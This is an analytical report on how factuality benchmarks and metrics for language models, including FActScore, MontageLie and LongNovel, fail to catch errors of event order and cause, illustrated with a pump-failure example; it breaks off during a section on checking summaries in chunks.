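# Causal and temporal errors that factuality benchmarks miss, and the consistency checks that can find them

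## What factuality benchmarks score, and what causal and temporal claims add

In research on large language models, factuality is how closely the text a model writes agrees with the facts. Models such as GPT and Gemini write fluent prose even when they lack the information it requires, and researchers call the false or unsupported parts hallucinations. Developers and independent testers measure factuality with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or writing tasks, each with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks compare the model's text with general knowledge, and others compare it with a document supplied with the task. In this report, the *output* is the text a model writes, and the *source text* is the document or evidence a tester checks it against.

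Most factuality benchmarks measure the share of answers or statements that are correct. They either use questions with one right answer each or use a program to split a long output into separate statements. An account of events also has an order, and words such as "before", "because" and "prevented" express links between the facts. A writer can get a link wrong even when every event is right.

### The pump example

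A three-sentence incident note will do as a source text:

> The pump of a 5,000-litre tank failed. The operator then closed a valve because of the failure. The tank overflowed because the pump had failed.

Suppose that two models summarise it, with these results:

> Output A: The operator of a 5,000-litre tank closed a valve. The pump then failed, and the tank overflowed.

> Output B: The pump of a 5,000-litre tank failed. The operator then closed a valve. The closed valve caused the tank to overflow.

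Both outputs give the correct tank size, and all three events happened. Output A contains a *temporal error* because it puts real events in the wrong order. The term also covers placing an event at the wrong time, such as in the wrong year. Output B has the order right but contains a *causal error*, which means naming a wrong cause, reversing cause and effect, or stating a cause where the source text supports none. An engineer who relied on Output B would inspect the valve procedure and not the pump. Output A may mislead in a similar way, since many readers will suspect that closing the valve broke the pump, even though the output contains no causal word.

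### Short-answer benchmarks

The simplest tests ask a question with one short, indisputable answer and have the model reply from memory. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts an older OpenAI benchmark from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the removed questions shared a source page with another question, closely resembled one, relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content, or belonged to an over-represented topic or type of answer. Far fewer were removed because sources conflicted or because every leading model got them right. One question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, another for the drummer who opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California. A second language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly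 and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

Other tests of this kind use the same design. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four benchmarks from Google. One of them, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that each ask for exactly one fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics. Its score runs from −100 to 100, and wrong answers lower it but refusals do not.

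Short-answer tests are still in use in late 2026, though their maintainers have had to adjust them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, and *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August, still lists the benchmark among its tests. The research group Epoch AI also runs it, and in August 2026 began telling models to give their single best guess. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, it did so because models differed so much in how often they declined to answer (82% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from its own benchmark. The highest accuracy on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, was 68% that autumn, from Claude Fable 5.1.

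These tests do cover time, but mostly by asking for a date. Epoch AI sorts the answers in SimpleQA Verified into dates (22%), persons (20%), numbers (19%), places (15%) and other (25%). Haas and colleagues classed only 7.3% of the questions as needing several steps. Some questions in the FACTS suite depend on chronological order, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out earliest, but the answer is still a single title, and the grader checks that title. A benchmark could ask "What made the tank overflow?" in the same format. A right answer would show that the model can name the cause when asked, but it would be little evidence about the causal claims the same model makes unprompted in the middle of a long summary.

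### Fact-by-fact metrics and FActScore

Long outputs need another method because a page of text is rarely all right or all wrong. A *fact-by-fact metric* checks small pieces of the output separately and averages the verdicts. Most of these metrics are modeled on FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built to grade biographies against English Wikipedia. FActScore has four steps.

The metric first splits the output into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A program divides the output into sentences and gives them one at a time to a language model, with worked examples in the prompt. In one example, "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" becomes four statements, beginning with "He was an American". Human experts who reviewed the model's atomic facts split 18% of them further and merged 34%.

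The second step is retrieval. For each atomic fact, a search program fetches five passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the person's Wikipedia page.

In the third step, verification, a language model receives the passages and the atomic fact, followed by the question "True or False?". Some variants add a second check that hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates, from the text of Wikipedia, how likely the hidden word was. These variants count a fact as supported only if it passes both checks.

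Last, the metric averages. For an output $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$, and a source of knowledge $C$,

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}\,[\,C\text{ supports }a\,]$$

The bracket counts 1 if $C$ supports the fact $a$ and 0 if it does not, so $f(y)$ is simply the supported share. The score of a whole model $M$ is the mean of this share over all prompts $x$ in a set $X$ to which the model gives an answer $M_x$:

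$$\text{FActScore}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,[\,f(M_x)\mid M_x\text{ responds}\,]$$

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. An open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps all three. The formula also measures only precision, so a biography of Mary I of England can score high while leaving out how she returned to the line of succession, which explains why she became queen.

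Splitting the pump note example might yield four atomic facts: the tank holds 5,000 litres, the pump failed, the operator closed a valve, and the tank overflowed. The source text supports all four, so Outputs A and B both score 100%. If the splitter also kept "The closed valve caused the overflow" as a fifth statement, Output B's score would fall to 80%, so the score depends heavily on which statements the splitter keeps.

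Many metrics of this family check statements by testing for *entailment*. A text entails a statement if a reader who accepts the text must also accept the statement. "The pump failed at noon" entails "The pump failed", but not vice versa. A text can also contradict a statement or be neutral towards it, and programs for natural language inference sort pairs of texts into these three classes. A tester can use entailment to check links as well as single events, if the link is there to check. For example, the pump note contradicts "The pump failed after the operator closed the valve".

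Min and colleagues compared the automatic version with the judgments of fact-checkers, who labeled the atomic facts in biographies from three systems of the time. By the human labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The best automatic variant for each system came within 1.4, 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points of these scores, which is the basis for the "less than 2%" error rate in the paper's abstract. That error rate is a difference between two averages, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The variant that came within 0.1 points for PerplexityAI was poor at spotting individual unsupported facts, with an F1 of only 51.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of its "unsupported" verdicts that were right with the share of unsupported facts that it found. In a small pilot on summaries of research papers, the gap between the averages was 7.4 points.

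The gap between the human and machine scores, whatever its size, is a difference in the share of atomic facts counted as supported. Both scores are averages over separate statements, and neither measures whether the links between those statements are correct. The closest the annotation came to checking links was an instruction to read each fact together with the sentence it came from. If a sentence placed Marie Curie at the Sorbonne when she won her Nobel Prize, "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" counted as supported only if she was there at that time. The instruction did not cover links between sentences, and the automatic verifier receives each atomic fact without its sentence.

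Fact-by-fact checking can catch wrong dates, because a date usually ends up inside an atomic fact that a verifier can compare with the source. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and found that a third of them each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a word such as a date, number or name. In one, the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023, three years later than he actually did. Output A contains no dates, so it cannot have this kind of error.

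Developers still report factuality in this form. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts from FActScore and a similar benchmark called LongFact. A grader model listed the factual claims in each response, and other copies of it checked the claims in batches of ten with a web browser. On the FActScore prompts, OpenAI found errors in 1.0% of its main reasoning model's claims with browsing on and 3.7% with browsing off. The checking model could see the whole response, so it could in principle detect a claim that was misleading in context, but it judged each claim separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still reports the percentage of claims with a factual error, along with the percentage of responses with at least one.

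### Whole-text judges and AUC-ROC

A *whole-text judge* is a language model that reads the source text and the entire output and gives one score. Because the output isn't split, the judge sees its original order and connecting words. FACTS Grounding, another part of Google's suite, uses this method. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as summarising the outcomes of a medical study, and writes a long response. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then each decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response "not accurate". The judges also disqualify responses that evade the request, since a vague answer can easily be accurate.

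A judge can see the links and still miss a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings on 320 responses, about four fifths of which the humans had rated accurate. The two judges agreed with the humans on 76% and 72% of the responses, slightly less than a judge would by calling everything accurate. Their F1 scores for identifying inaccurate responses were 46 and 50. These figures cover all kinds of unsupported claims, so they don't show how well the judges detect errors of order and cause in particular. The benchmark is also an undemanding test of causal claims, because its prompt writers were told to avoid requests that require logical reasoning.

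Researchers comparing a whole-text judge with a fact-by-fact metric need a measure that does not depend on the score threshold each one uses to separate good texts from bad. They usually use *AUC-ROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if a metric gives three correct summaries 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5, the correct summary scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A perfect metric scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. A metric that gives full marks to both a faithful summary of the pump note and Output A has produced a tie, and if it ties on every such pair, it also scores 50%. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*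 (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) uses AUC-ROC for MontageLie, a benchmark of true statements in a misleading order.

### Causal graphs and four causal errors

A *causal graph* shows events or variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph of the pump note has two arrows, pump failure → valve closure and pump failure → overflow. An arrow usually means that changing the cause would have changed the effect, so if the pump had kept running, the tank would not have overflowed. No arrow connects the valve closure and the overflow. They occur together because they share a cause, which makes the mistake in Output B easy to believe.

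Two properties of these graphs matter for checking. In a graph of single events, the arrows never form a loop, because an event cannot bring about its own cause. A cause also comes before its effect, so every arrow implies an order. But a text can give an order without making a causal claim, as in "The pump failed, then the operator closed a valve", which leaves open whether the failure caused the operator to close the valve.

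Causal errors differ in how they change the arrows. The pump note can illustrate four of them if we add that the site's pumps fail more often in hot weeks and that this pump failed because a fuse had blown.

| Causal error | What the source text supports | What the output claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | pump failure → valve closure | valve closure → pump failure |
| Wrong cause | pump failure → overflow | valve closure → overflow (Output B) |
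| Correlation stated as cause | hot weeks and pump failures occur together, with no arrow | hot weather → pump failure |
| Indirect cause stated as direct | blown fuse → pump failure → overflow | blown fuse → overflow, with no step between |

Reversing cause and effect also reverses the order of the two events, so it always creates a temporal error. A check on order alone could catch this error if the source text gives the order. The same check would pass Output B, where the valve closes before the tank overflows, as it does in the note.

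Stating a correlation as a cause is an error relative to the source text, but the claim may still be true. Heat may well damage pumps, but the note doesn't give enough evidence to conclude that it does. A claim that fact-by-fact scoring marks as unsupported may also be true. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found that three were correct.

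The indirect cause is the most debatable of the four. The blown fuse did lead to the overflow through the pump, so a summary that omits the pump is still accurate. It becomes an error if it calls the fuse the direct or immediate cause, or if nothing in the source connects the fuse to the overflow. Annotators have to judge this from the wording, and they can reasonably disagree.

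## Why averaging separate facts loses order and cause

A fact-by-fact metric such as FActScore can give a true account and a scrambled one the same score, and a perfect verifier would not prevent it. Three premises lead to this result:

1. The metric reduces an output to a set of atomic facts and uses nothing else from the text.
2. The verifier compares each fact with the source text alone. Its verdict does not depend on the other facts, or on where the fact stood in the output.
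3. The score is the average of the verdicts.

An average stays the same however its terms are arranged. So if two outputs $y$ and $y'$ yield the same set of atomic facts, they get the same score, whatever order or connection each one asserts:

$$A_y=A_{y'}\;\Rightarrow\;f(y)=f(y')$$

Output A, which puts the valve closure before the pump failure, yields the same four supported facts as a summary with the events in the right order, so both score 4 out of 4. Three events can be arranged in six orders, and ten events in 3,628,800. If each event is described in a sentence that makes sense on its own, all of these orders get the same score.

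Changing the order of facts can also suggest a different cause. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike is violent towards her. She leaves him and afterwards goes out with John. A version that mentions her going out with John first contains only true statements, but it suggests that Amy provoked the violence.

Real metrics do not always satisfy the premises. A splitter may carry a word such as "then" into an atomic fact, and OpenAI's checker for GPT-5 had access to the whole response when judging each claim. The metric in *FactReasoner* (2025) models the logical relationships between atomic facts and retrieved passages, then calculates how likely each fact is to be true. Its output is still a separate probability for each fact and includes no score for the order in which the response presents them.

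### Whether the splitter can keep the link

The obvious reply is that a link can be an atomic fact too. Nothing in the formula rules out a statement that mentions two events. A splitter could treat the last sentence of Output B, "The closed valve caused the tank to overflow", in three ways:

| What the splitter keeps from that sentence | Supported facts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The tank overflowed" | 4 of 4 | 100% |
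| "The tank overflowed" and "The closed valve caused the overflow" | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Only "The closed valve caused the overflow" | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The reply therefore works for Output B if the splitter preserves the words that link the events. It can also work for Output A, since the splitter could rewrite "The pump then failed" as "The pump failed after the operator closed the valve". But if we delete "then" from Output A, most readers will still understand the events in the wrong order, and the splitter will have no linking word to preserve.

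Some splitters remove links on purpose. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) instruct their models to split "A because B" into A and B. In one of their examples, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline". This split gets perfect marks on two of their quality measures because each claim makes a single assertion and no name, date or number has disappeared. Tran and colleagues point out that the second claim no longer has a time. The split also drops the "because", which neither measure detects. Keeping the sentence whole would lower a splitter's score, because the check for single assertions treats an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because", as a violation.

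A different quality measure, the completeness score in *DecMetrics* (2025), could catch the loss. It estimates the probability that the split facts, merged back together, entail the original text. The statements that a crash happened and that an outage happened do not entail that the crash caused the outage, so a good inference model should give that split a low score.

### VeriFact and the links that SAFE drops

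Links also disappear when the splitter has not been instructed to remove them. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied SAFE, a metric that checks each fact through Google searches. In the paper's main example, a model's answer about the price of gold uses the word "making" to connect a cause to its effect. None of the facts SAFE extracted includes this connection. SAFE also extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" without its condition, that demand for gold jewellery disappears.

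Four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers to 14 prompts. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts per response and missed 1.24 relations of time, cause, reason or condition that the response stated. Of the extracted facts, 12.7% were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. The sample is small, and the annotators looked for missing relations only in text that a program had flagged as absent from the extracted facts. They would not have counted a link that a response implied only by sentence order.

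VeriFact, the metric that Liu and colleagues built, adds a repair stage to SAFE:

1. A program finds the longest stretch of text that each extracted fact shares with the response and marks it as covered. The words left over often include connectives such as "Afterward" or "due to".
2. Three language models judge whether the leftover words signal a relation of time or cause, and check that no other fact already states it. A yes from any of the three is enough.
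3. A language model writes an additional fact that states the relation.

In Output B, the word "caused" would be left over, and the added fact would put the false link before the verifier.

Together, the three models found 85% of the missing relations that annotators had marked. On a second set of responses, the repair reduced missing facts from 1.22 to 0.76 per response, so more than half remained. GPT-4o counted the missing facts and was also one of the three detection models, which could have made the repair look more effective than it was, but the figure was still 0.76 when the researchers left GPT-4o out of detection. They ran SAFE's splitter on an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a current model might drop fewer links.

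Lost context can make a score too high. When people completed the incomplete facts by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. The number of supported facts fell sharply, and the number of contradicted ones rose. These facts had lost a condition or some other context, and the study reports no comparable figure for missing causal links.

The length of the facts also matters. The VERIFY metric extracts roughly half as many facts as VeriFact, but longer ones, and it missed only 0.51 relations per response. Longer facts keep more connectives but make errors harder to locate.

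Two newer splitters try to keep the facts small without losing the links between them. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence, then write claims that preserve them. Across six test settings, the model averaged 71.75% on macro-F1, a measure of correct verdicts that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. This was two points higher than the best prompt-based splitter they compared it with. The tests covered errors of every kind, so the gain may have little to do with causal links.

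*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches cause and sequence links to facts as qualifiers. From a report of an explosion at a chemical plant, its splitter is meant to extract that the explosion occurred at an oil storage facility, with the qualifier "cause: oil leak". The fact and the qualifier each count as one unit in the score, so a text with the wrong cause loses one unit but still gets credit for the location. The scores correlate closely with human ones on ChatGPT biographies (0.89 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but those human scores are the shares of supported atomic facts in the FActScore data. The correlation therefore shows that TriQua reproduces the usual average, and is little evidence of whether its cause and sequence qualifiers are right.

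Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tell the splitter to extract only what the text states explicitly. This is sensible, because a splitter that turned every pair of neighbouring sentences into a causal claim would attribute many claims to the writer that they never made. But the rule also prevents an implied order or cause, as in Output A without "then" or the story of Amy, from reaching the verifier.

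### Dilution

Even if the splitter keeps a wrong causal link and the verifier rejects it, the score drops by only $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of atomic facts. A text with 20 facts and one wrong causal link scores 95%, the same as if the error were a wrong middle initial. Adding true details also raises the score. With 15 more correct facts about the site, Output B would rise from 80% to 95%, but its explanation of the accident would be just as wrong. Better models cannot fix this, because the average gives every fact equal weight.

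A stricter rule avoids dilution by rejecting the whole text if any fact fails. Magomere and colleagues use it for single sentences and short passages. As texts get longer, the rule wrongly rejects more of the correct ones. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct facts, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless text with 32 facts has a 52% chance of passing. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger saw a milder form of this problem on short claims. Their method rejected a claim if it rejected any part of it, and it rejected too many correct claims.

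### When both events are in the evidence

The verifier can also accept a false causal link. To check "The closed valve caused the overflow", it receives passages that mention a closed valve and an overflow. The verdict should depend on whether the passages show that the closed valve caused the overflow, but a language model may answer "True" because both events appear in them.

This is a prediction about how models behave, and so is the loss of connectives during splitting. Finding out how often either happens requires data. But the tie between two orderings and the dilution of a single error follow mathematically from the method, so they hold for any metric that satisfies the three premises, however good its splitter and verifier are.

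In an example from Tran and colleagues, a verifier makes this kind of mistake, and splitting the claims corrects it. Two claims about the gene variant APOE4 are identical except that one has it "delaying" the degeneration of certain neurons and the other has it "causing" the degeneration. SciFact, the dataset they come from, labels one claim as supported and the other as refuted. When the verifier judged each claim whole, it accepted both, which the researchers attribute to strong evidence for the rest of the sentence outweighing the wrong verb. When they split each claim into three shorter ones, the verb stayed inside a single short claim, and the verifier rejected the wrong version.

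So splitting a claim can expose a causal error when the cause and effect stay together in one statement. The result in this example also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Tran and colleagues count a claim as refuted if any part of it is refuted, whereas an average would have scored the wrong version two out of three. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds or fails.

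### Structured rubrics in GAMUT

Another approach is to decide in advance what a good answer must contain and in what order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this in GAMUT, a benchmark that Meta released in August 2026. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how it is made. The benchmark measures completeness, or how much of a full answer the response supplies.

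Chen and colleagues argue that a list of independent yes-or-no facts misrepresents many good answers. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good, so no particular dish should be required. Order matters when the question is how an object reached its modern form, and an answer that puts the milestones in the wrong order is wrong even if each milestone is correct.

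Their rubrics therefore use five types of item. *Simple knowledge* is a single fact. A *strict list* is a set whose members are all required, and a *flexible list* is a pool from which the answer must name enough members. A *process* is a series of steps in a meaningful order, and a *relationship* is a connection or contrast between things. Fixed rules turn each item into simple checks for a judge model. For a process, there is one check for whether each step is present and another for whether the required steps are in order. The order check ignores missing steps and passes if the steps that appear are in the right order.

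GAMUT's final rubric is still a flat list of simple checks, but it includes some that cover several facts at once. This addresses the objection to lists in which every check covers one isolated fact.

For each check, the judge decides whether the response meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ as the counts of these four verdicts, the score for checks of equal importance is

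$$s=\frac{M+0.5P-2C}{M+P+S+2C}$$

A contradiction lowers the score more than an omission does. If we treat the pump note as a process with three required steps, Output A passes the three presence checks and fails the order check. Its score is $(3-2)/(3+2)$, or 20%, if the judge calls the wrong order a contradiction, and 75% if the judge calls it a miss. FActScore gives the same text 100%. GAMUT also sorts checks into three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that minor details cannot outweigh the main point.

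Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%, and Llama 3.2 11B scored lowest, at 5.1%. Omissions were far more common than errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Its score rose to 73.7% when each question included the name of the photograph's subject, so part of the difficulty was recognising what the picture showed.

These results give little information about order and cause. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions need some structure beyond simple facts, but most of that structure is flexible lists, which appear in 86% of questions. Only 17% include an ordered process and 6% an explicit relationship, and the main results have no separate score for the order checks. A rubric can also test only what its writers anticipated, so the score does not change if a response adds a false cause that no check mentions.

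### The case for keeping separate facts

Scoring facts separately shows where an error is. Output B's score of 80% comes with a list of five statements, with "The closed valve caused the overflow" marked as unsupported. An engineer can compare that line with the incident note in seconds, whereas a judge that returned only 0.8 for the whole text would leave the engineer to find the problem. Zheng and colleagues criticise fact-by-fact metrics for ignoring order, but they still want a metric built from small parts because many applications require identifying which detail is wrong. Small facts also make better search queries than whole paragraphs, and Chen and colleagues chose simple checks for GAMUT because judge models apply them more consistently than complex criteria.

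Splitting may also make the verdicts more accurate, but this seems to depend on the verifier. Tran and colleagues found that splitting raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on SciFact from 54% to 80%. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested much larger models on short claims with the evidence supplied. Judging each claim whole scored slightly higher than TriQua with a 397-billion-parameter model (an F1 of 86.2 against 85.9) and clearly higher with a 122-billion-parameter model (87.6 against 83.5). Strong models may therefore gain little accuracy from splitting short claims, but a list of separate verdicts is much easier for a person to audit.

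## Experiments that reorder or relink true statements

A metric that checks each fact separately should give a faithful summary and a scrambled copy of it the same score, but one that judges the whole text might detect the change. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of metric on MontageLie. The name comes from film montage, in which an editor gives real footage a new meaning by rearranging it.

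### How MontageLie makes its lies

The benchmark starts from 1,303 long source texts, each with a summary. Of these sources, 637 are literary texts from the BookSum collection and 666 are television transcripts from the SummScreen collection. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. Zheng and colleagues counted the original summaries as correct and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to turn each one into four false versions.

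The model first lists the events of the summary in chronological order and replaces pronouns with names, so that each event makes sense alone. A program then shuffles the list by a set amount. To measure the amount, it counts inversions, which are pairs of events that stand in the wrong order relative to each other. A list of $n$ events contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the degree of shuffling is

$$\text{ShuffleD}=\frac{\text{Inv}(\pi)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

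where $\text{Inv}(\pi)$ is the number of inversions in the new order $\pi$. The value is 0 for the original order and 1 for the exact reverse. Output A from the pump example has three events and therefore three pairs. Only the valve closure and the pump failure have changed places, so its degree of shuffling is 1/3.

Each summary yields four lies, one for each range of the share of event pairs inverted: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). The labels describe difficulty for the metric, since a nearly reversed story should be easier to spot than a slightly disordered one. Ten events form 45 pairs, so an easy lie has 36 to 40 inversions and an extreme one has 3 to 6. The program randomly picks a number of inversions within the range, then a random order with exactly that many.

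Finally, the model writes up the shuffled events as prose. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the new order, so they supplied one event at a time. In each prompt, they give the model the text so far, tell it that the new event happened afterwards, and instruct it to add the event with as few changes as possible and without phrases such as "next". Most of the lies therefore resemble Output A without "then", conveying the wrong order mainly through the sequence of sentences rather than through linking words.

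A correct summary can also depart from chronological order, for example by opening with the ending, so the model rewrote every summary and every lie with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, without changing the meaning. Each source text therefore comes with two correct summaries and eight lies. The rewritten texts received much the same scores as the originals. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as robustness, though a metric that hardly responds to order would produce the same result.

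Two annotators, one an author of the paper, checked 200 lies and 200 rewritten texts. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% of the lies differed in meaning from the original summary, at least 98% kept its events, and at least 94% read smoothly. The annotators overlapped on only five of the benchmark's items, and they agreed on 87.5% to 100% of the labels for the lies in those items, depending on the question. They judged whether the meaning had changed, but not whether the lie suggested a wrong cause.

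### Results on MontageLie

The table gives AUC-ROC in percent, where 50 is chance:

| Metric | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (with GPT-4o mini) | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1 (counts shared words) | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| SummaC-Conv (checks sentences) | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| AlignScore (checks sentences) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
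| Qwen3-32B as whole-text judge | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini as whole-text judge | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore performs at chance at every level of shuffling, as expected if its score does not depend on order. The same small model does almost 14 points better when used to judge the whole text. Its score also falls as the shuffling gets milder, which suggests that it responds to order. But it is far from reliable, ranking the correct summary higher only about 69% of the time even when at least four fifths of the event pairs are in the wrong order.

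Zheng and colleagues suggest that SummaC-Conv and AlignScore beat FActScore because they split a text into sentences, which are larger pieces than FActScore uses. But both metrics do about equally well on a nearly reversed story and a slightly disordered one, so they don't seem to be responding to order. ROUGE-1, which ignores order, still reaches 54%. People wrote the original summaries and a model wrote the lies, so the lead over chance may come largely from differences in wording. Those differences could also account for a few of the judges' points.

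The setup also put the judges at a disadvantage. Their prompt asked for a consistency rating from 1 to 5 and described a consistent text as one whose statements all follow from the source, without mentioning order. A judge that applied this definition literally could give a lie the top rating, because every statement in it is true. The judges also had to reply with only the number, so they could not write out their reasoning first. Apart from GPT-4o mini, they were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and those with fewer than 4 billion performed at chance.

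The 64% therefore comes from a small 2024 model with a prompt that was not about the order of events. A stronger model explicitly told to compare the order of events would probably do better, but using a stronger model in FActScore would not help here.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written lies may contain patterns that human misinformation lacks, and that the benchmark covers only English. MontageLie is also meant to distort causes, but the program shuffles events regardless of which ones are causally connected. One inversion may put a break-up before the violence that led to it, and another may swap two unrelated scenes. A metric can therefore do well by comparing order alone, which is how DoveScore, the metric Zheng and colleagues built in response, improves on FActScore. MontageLie doesn't contain lies like Output B, which puts events in the right order but explicitly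 states the wrong cause.

### Newer judges on LongNovel

The benchmark *LongNovel* (August 2026) covers stated causes as well as order. It uses newer judges and much longer sources, which are runs of consecutive chapters from Chinese and English books. The test set has 600 summaries: 200 for sources of about 16,000 tokens, 200 for 32,000, 100 for 64,000 and 100 for 100,000. Half of the summaries at each length contain errors.

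The benchmark sorts errors into eight types. Six concern the content of single statements: wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships between characters, statements turned into their opposites, altered events and invented events. The other two are temporal errors, such as the wrong order in Output A, and causal errors, such as the false cause in Output B.

Of the 600 summaries, 212 are condensed versions of human-written ones. Another 156 are human-written summaries in which language models planted errors of chosen types. GPT-4o and two open models wrote the remaining 232 without being told to make mistakes, and three other models labeled which of these contained errors. About half of the flawed summaries contain planted errors, and the published scores combine planted and unplanted errors.

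Two researchers checked 204 of the test summaries and reached an agreement of 0.902 on whether a summary contained an error. *LongNovel* also gives the agreement for each type of error as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. It was lowest for temporal errors (0.820, from 34 cases) and perfect for causal ones (1.000, from 23 cases). The perfect score is surprising because people can reasonably disagree about causes, but the researchers saw each flawed summary next to a sound one, which makes an altered reason easier to notice than it would be in a summary read alone.

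The judges rated each summary from 0 to 5, and a rating of 2 or below counted as "flawed". The metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct summaries that a judge passes and the share of flawed summaries that it catches. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Judge and method | 16k tokens | 32k | 64k | 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat, whole text | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
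| DeepSeek-v4-flash, whole text | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, whole text | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3, whole text | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, in chunks | – | – | 0.830 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-v3, in chunks | – | – | 0.510 | 0.500 |

*LongNovel* describes a general decline in scores as texts get longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash improved from 0.785 to 0.830. GPT-5.2-chat fell from 0.785 to 0.740, with a rise in between. Neither trend is firm, because the greatest length has only 100 summaries and the 95% confidence intervals there run from 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2-chat and from 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. The layout of the prompt can matter more than the length. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 when the summary came after the novel and 0.40 when it came before.

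Temporal and causal errors were generally the hardest types to detect. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.81% of the wrong numbers but only 36.25% of the temporal errors, and two smaller models, InternLM2.5-7B and MiniCheck-7B, found no temporal or causal errors. These rates count an error as found only if the judge's explanation points to it. GPT-5.2-chat could miss most of the temporal errors and still catch between 74% and 80% of the flawed summaries at each length because a summary often contains several errors, and a judge needs to find only one of them to reject it.

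One failure that *LongNovel* analyses involves a different kind of wrong link. In a novel about a Chinese emperor, one general has left for a distant war with 70,000 men, and the emperor himself leads 40,000 against a rebellion. The summary states that the emperor sent 70,000 troops and put down the rebellion, which attaches the figure from the general's campaign to the emperor's. DeepSeek-v4 gave the summary full marks and reported no errors.

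### Checking a novel in chunks

Long sources take a lot of resources to process and are easy to misread, so *LongNovel* also tried checking summaries piece by piece. A program splits the novel into blocks of 3,500 characters and the summary into pieces of around 75 characters, always cutting at the end of a sentence. It finds the blocks most similar to each piece, and the judge scores the piece against those blocks. If the piece fails, the judge checks it again against the full text. The summary passes only if every piece passes.

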